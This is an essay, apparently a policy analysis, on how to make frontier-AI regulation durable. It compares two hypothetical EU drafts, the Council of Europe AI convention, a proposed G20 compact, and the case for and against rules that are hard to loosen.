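Enacting the same duty in several jurisdictions spreads the risk of losing it. Suppose three places require developers to report serious incidents, and each has a 30% chance of dropping the duty within five years. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all three drop it is under 3%. But if 20 percentage points of each 30% come from a single event that would end all three duties, such as a federal law overriding three state laws, the chance of losing all three is about 20%.

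By this reasoning, a third American state adds less protection than a country outside the United States. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to fit both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, so it would still need the framework if one of them disappeared. But similar laws also give companies a good argument for replacing them with a single, weaker law.

### Two drafts of the same duty

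As an example of these choices, suppose that in January 2027 the EU adopts one of two drafts of a duty to test frontier models and report serious incidents.

Draft A is short:

> From 1 January 2029, providers of high-risk AI systems and of frontier models shall test them in accordance with harmonised standards and report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission may amend the definition of frontier models by delegated act.

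Draft B is longer:

> (1) From 1 April 2027, providers of frontier models shall report serious incidents to the AI Office within 72 hours. (2) From 1 October 2027, providers shall test each frontier model for the dangers listed in the annex. Until the Commission recognises a testing standard, they shall follow a method they have published, which the Office may reject. (3) The Commission may add models, dangers and tests by delegated act. It may remove them only if the level of protection does not fall. (4) Providers shall pay an annual fee that covers the Office's supervision.

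Suppose both drafts have a strictness of 60, the seven members hold positions from 30 to 90, and five must agree to any change. Nobody can loosen either draft at the start.

In spring 2028 a change of majority lowers every member's position by 20, to between 10 and 70. Draft A has not started to apply, so companies still face its full cost, and five members now want something looser. Draft B has been producing incident reports for a year, and companies have paid for their tests. Suppose this experience halves the shift, so members' positions on Draft B range from 20 to 80. Only four members want it looser, because the fifth most lenient is content with 60.

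In autumn 2028 the standards bodies announce that the testing standard will be two years late. Draft A now looks unworkable, and each member's position on it drops by another 10. Draft B's fallback stays in force, so the delay does not affect companies.

The Commission then proposes a simplification law that would postpone the high-risk duties. Draft A puts high-risk systems and frontier models in the same sentence with a shared date, so the postponement covers both unless someone separates them. Five members, with positions from 0 to 40, prefer a rule of 40 or looser, and hard bargaining moves Draft A from 60 to 40. The proposal does not cover Draft B, so opponents of Draft B have to write their own amendment and find a fifth vote.

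| Event | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Change of majority | Five members want it looser | Four members want it looser |
| Missed standard | Support falls again | Fallback method stays in force |
| Commission proposal | Postponed and cut to 40 | Stays at 60 |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that experience cancels half the shift. It may cancel much less, since the literacy duty had already applied for months when the Council agreed to take it off companies. If experience cancelled nothing, five members would want Draft B looser too, and its only remaining protection would be that the Commission's proposal left it out. Draft B would also fall to 50 if the elections had lowered every position by 40, because five members would want it looser even after experience cancelled half of that larger shift. Opponents could also win the fifth vote by offering a concession elsewhere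 in the package.

Draft B is also weaker in its first years than it looks, because each company chooses its own testing method. The fee matters because the Office can reject a poor method only if it has staff who can recognise one.

### Treaties

A treaty can protect a rule by requiring foreign governments to agree to any change. The most advanced example for AI is the framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in Vilnius by the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The organisation's Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it, so each party is a veto player.

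Leaving the treaty is much easier than amending it. A party only has to send a notice, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after the three-month notice period ends. A government that gave notice on 10 January would no longer be bound from 1 May. Making a treaty hard to amend keeps its text stable, but it protects the public less if governments can easily leave.

The convention also leaves out much of what a frontier commitment would need. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which would include much pre-release testing of models. Each party declares how it will deal with private companies and can amend that declaration at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial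 Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway promised to apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, and had not entered into force. It needs five ratifications to do so, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. EU countries will not ratify it themselves, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that only the Union should become a party.

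Under that decision, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. Treaties that the EU concludes rank above its ordinary laws, so in principle a court could strike down an amendment to the Act that breached the convention. In practice the convention's duties are general, such as adopting measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", and the Act supplies nearly all the detail. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, eight days after negotiators had agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk duties. The convention probably would not have prevented the postponement even if it had been in force.

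Drafters can make a treaty harder to escape. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, keeps protecting existing investments for twenty years after a country leaves. The EU withdrew in 2025, after many European governments came to see the treaty as an obstacle to climate policy, but investors from outside the EU can still rely on it until 2045. A similar clause in an AI treaty would make leaving nearly pointless, even if the treaty turned out to be a mistake.

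British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed another international route, a "Manchester Compact" among members of the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would rest on four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement doesn't say whether the Compact would be legally binding. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

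The G20 decides by consensus, so its most reluctant member limits how strict an agreement can be. Suppose seven governments prefer strictness levels of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and having no rule counts as 0. The government at 10 will accept anything up to 20, which is as far from its preference as having no rule, so a compact with all seven can't be stricter than 20. Without the two most lenient governments, the limit rises to 60. But the governments Britain would most like to exclude to get a strict text may be the ones whose companies build the most capable models.

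Recent events suggest a low limit on how strict lasting frontier-AI commitments can be. In September 2026 the G20 backed an American framework for light regulation, with support from China and Russia, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling the meeting that authorities should regulate "practical and actual harm" and not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". His objection covers a duty to test models for dangers that have not yet occurred.

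Britain has also tied its domestic rules to these talks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the talks drag on, Britain will by default have no such law. A government that wanted a stronger default could pass its own reporting duty first and offer to replace it with the international one.

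### The argument for durable rules

The case for making frontier rules hard to loosen has four premises.

1. The most capable models could cause harm that nobody can repair afterwards.
2. Companies that compete with each other will take too few precautions unless a rule binds their rivals too.
3. A rule changes what companies do only if they expect it to last.
4. Pressure to loosen the rule will often come from costs, elections or rivalry between countries, and not from evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

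If all four are true, lawmakers should make it harder to loosen such a rule than to tighten it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both take account of what rivals do in their safety frameworks, which gives the second premise some support. In the spring of 2026, some companies seem to have planned on a delay before lawmakers had adopted one, which fits the third premise. Critics of durable rules rarely need to dispute either premise.

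The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and the omnibus offers evidence for and against it. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties largely because the standards were missing, which was a legitimate reason. But they exempted machinery from the Act's direct application after one government campaigned for it, and softened the literacy duty after the Commission had estimated the savings. A protective procedure can't easily be limited to unjustified changes, so it would have made the postponement harder along with the other two.

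### The case against

Critics argue that early rules are likely to be wrong. The AI Security Institute told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A law that locked in today's tests might require companies to spend money on methods that give false reassurance.

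EU biofuels policy, one of Jordan and Moore's four cases, shows how a doubtful rule can last. In 2009 the EU set a target that in practice relied heavily on fuel from crops. Researchers then warned that growing those crops could push food farming into forests and grassland, cancelling much of the climate benefit. In 2012 the Commission proposed to limit crop-based fuels to 5% of energy used in transport. By then companies had built plants and farmers had buyers, and lawmakers settled on 7% in 2015. Policy feedback had worked as intended, but it protected the wrong rule. Large developers could come to defend frontier AI rules in a similar way if compliance costs kept smaller rivals out.

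Thresholds based on computation are especially likely to become outdated, because a fixed figure can become both too high to catch every dangerous model and too low to single out the most advanced ones. Forbidding officials to raise the figure fixes neither problem. Galvin and Hacker found that when American lawmakers failed to update rules on labour, health care, welfare and disability insurance, the outdated rules led groups to mobilise for change but also narrowed their options.

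The most fundamental objection is that voters who elect a new parliament expect it to be able to change the law, including laws its predecessor thought vital. Constitutions do restrict later majorities, but usually to protect basic rights or the democratic process, and after wider debate than an AI law receives. On this view, a government that wants to bind its successors should have to win the argument for a constitutional change, not avoid it through clever drafting.

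Defenders of durable rules can answer that an irreparable disaster would restrict future majorities far more than any statute. That argument justifies protecting little beyond rules against irreparable harm, and it doesn't cover a literacy duty or a registration form. Most of the choices described here also leave later majorities free to act. An early start, a working standard and a funded supervisor make repeal less attractive without changing the voting rules, which restricts later majorities much less than a treaty that binds for twenty years.

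How much protection a rule should have depends on how likely it is to be mistaken. The table compares an ordinary law with a protected one, using invented probabilities and assuming that losing a sound rule does 10 units of harm and keeping a mistaken one does 5.

| | Ordinary law | Protected law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that lawmakers loosen a sound rule | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that they correct a mistaken rule | 90% | 20% |
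| Expected loss if the rule has a 30% chance of being mistaken | 2.25 | 1.55 |
| Expected loss if the rule has a 50% chance of being mistaken | 1.75 | 2.25 |

Protection is worth having at 30% but not at 50%, and the break-even point is about 42%. So whether frontier rules in general should last matters less than which parts of them lawmakers can be fairly sure about.

### Temporary and conditional commitments

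Critics who accept that some rules are necessary often prefer a sunset clause because it forces lawmakers to look at the evidence again. However, a proposer who favors lenient rules can use the renewal to weaken them.

Others prefer conditional commitments, which take effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a company or government might promise strict security once a model can help build a biological weapon. If models never reach that point, nobody has taken unnecessary precautions. These commitments work only if someone can tell when the condition is met, and Anthropic gave the difficulty of telling as one reason for rewriting its policy.

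Governments can also make a commitment depend on what other governments do. The EU promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to the 30% target. Such a promise is easy to make because the weaker commitment is the default and the government making it usually judges whether the others have done enough.

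Jordan and Moore's *Durable climate policies for turbulent times* describes how the EU has paired long-term climate targets with revisions planned in advance. A frontier-AI law could likewise combine lasting and temporary rules. The duties to test models and report incidents would be permanent, while the list of required tests would expire every three years unless lawmakers or officials renewed it. If the list expired, companies would follow their own published methods under the fallback in Draft B.

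Incident reporting is the strongest candidate for a permanent rule. It costs little compared with testing, it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how models become dangerous, and regulators would learn from the reports whether the other duties were mistaken. The computing threshold is the weakest candidate, and a deadline for officials to set a new figure would work better than a ban on changing it.
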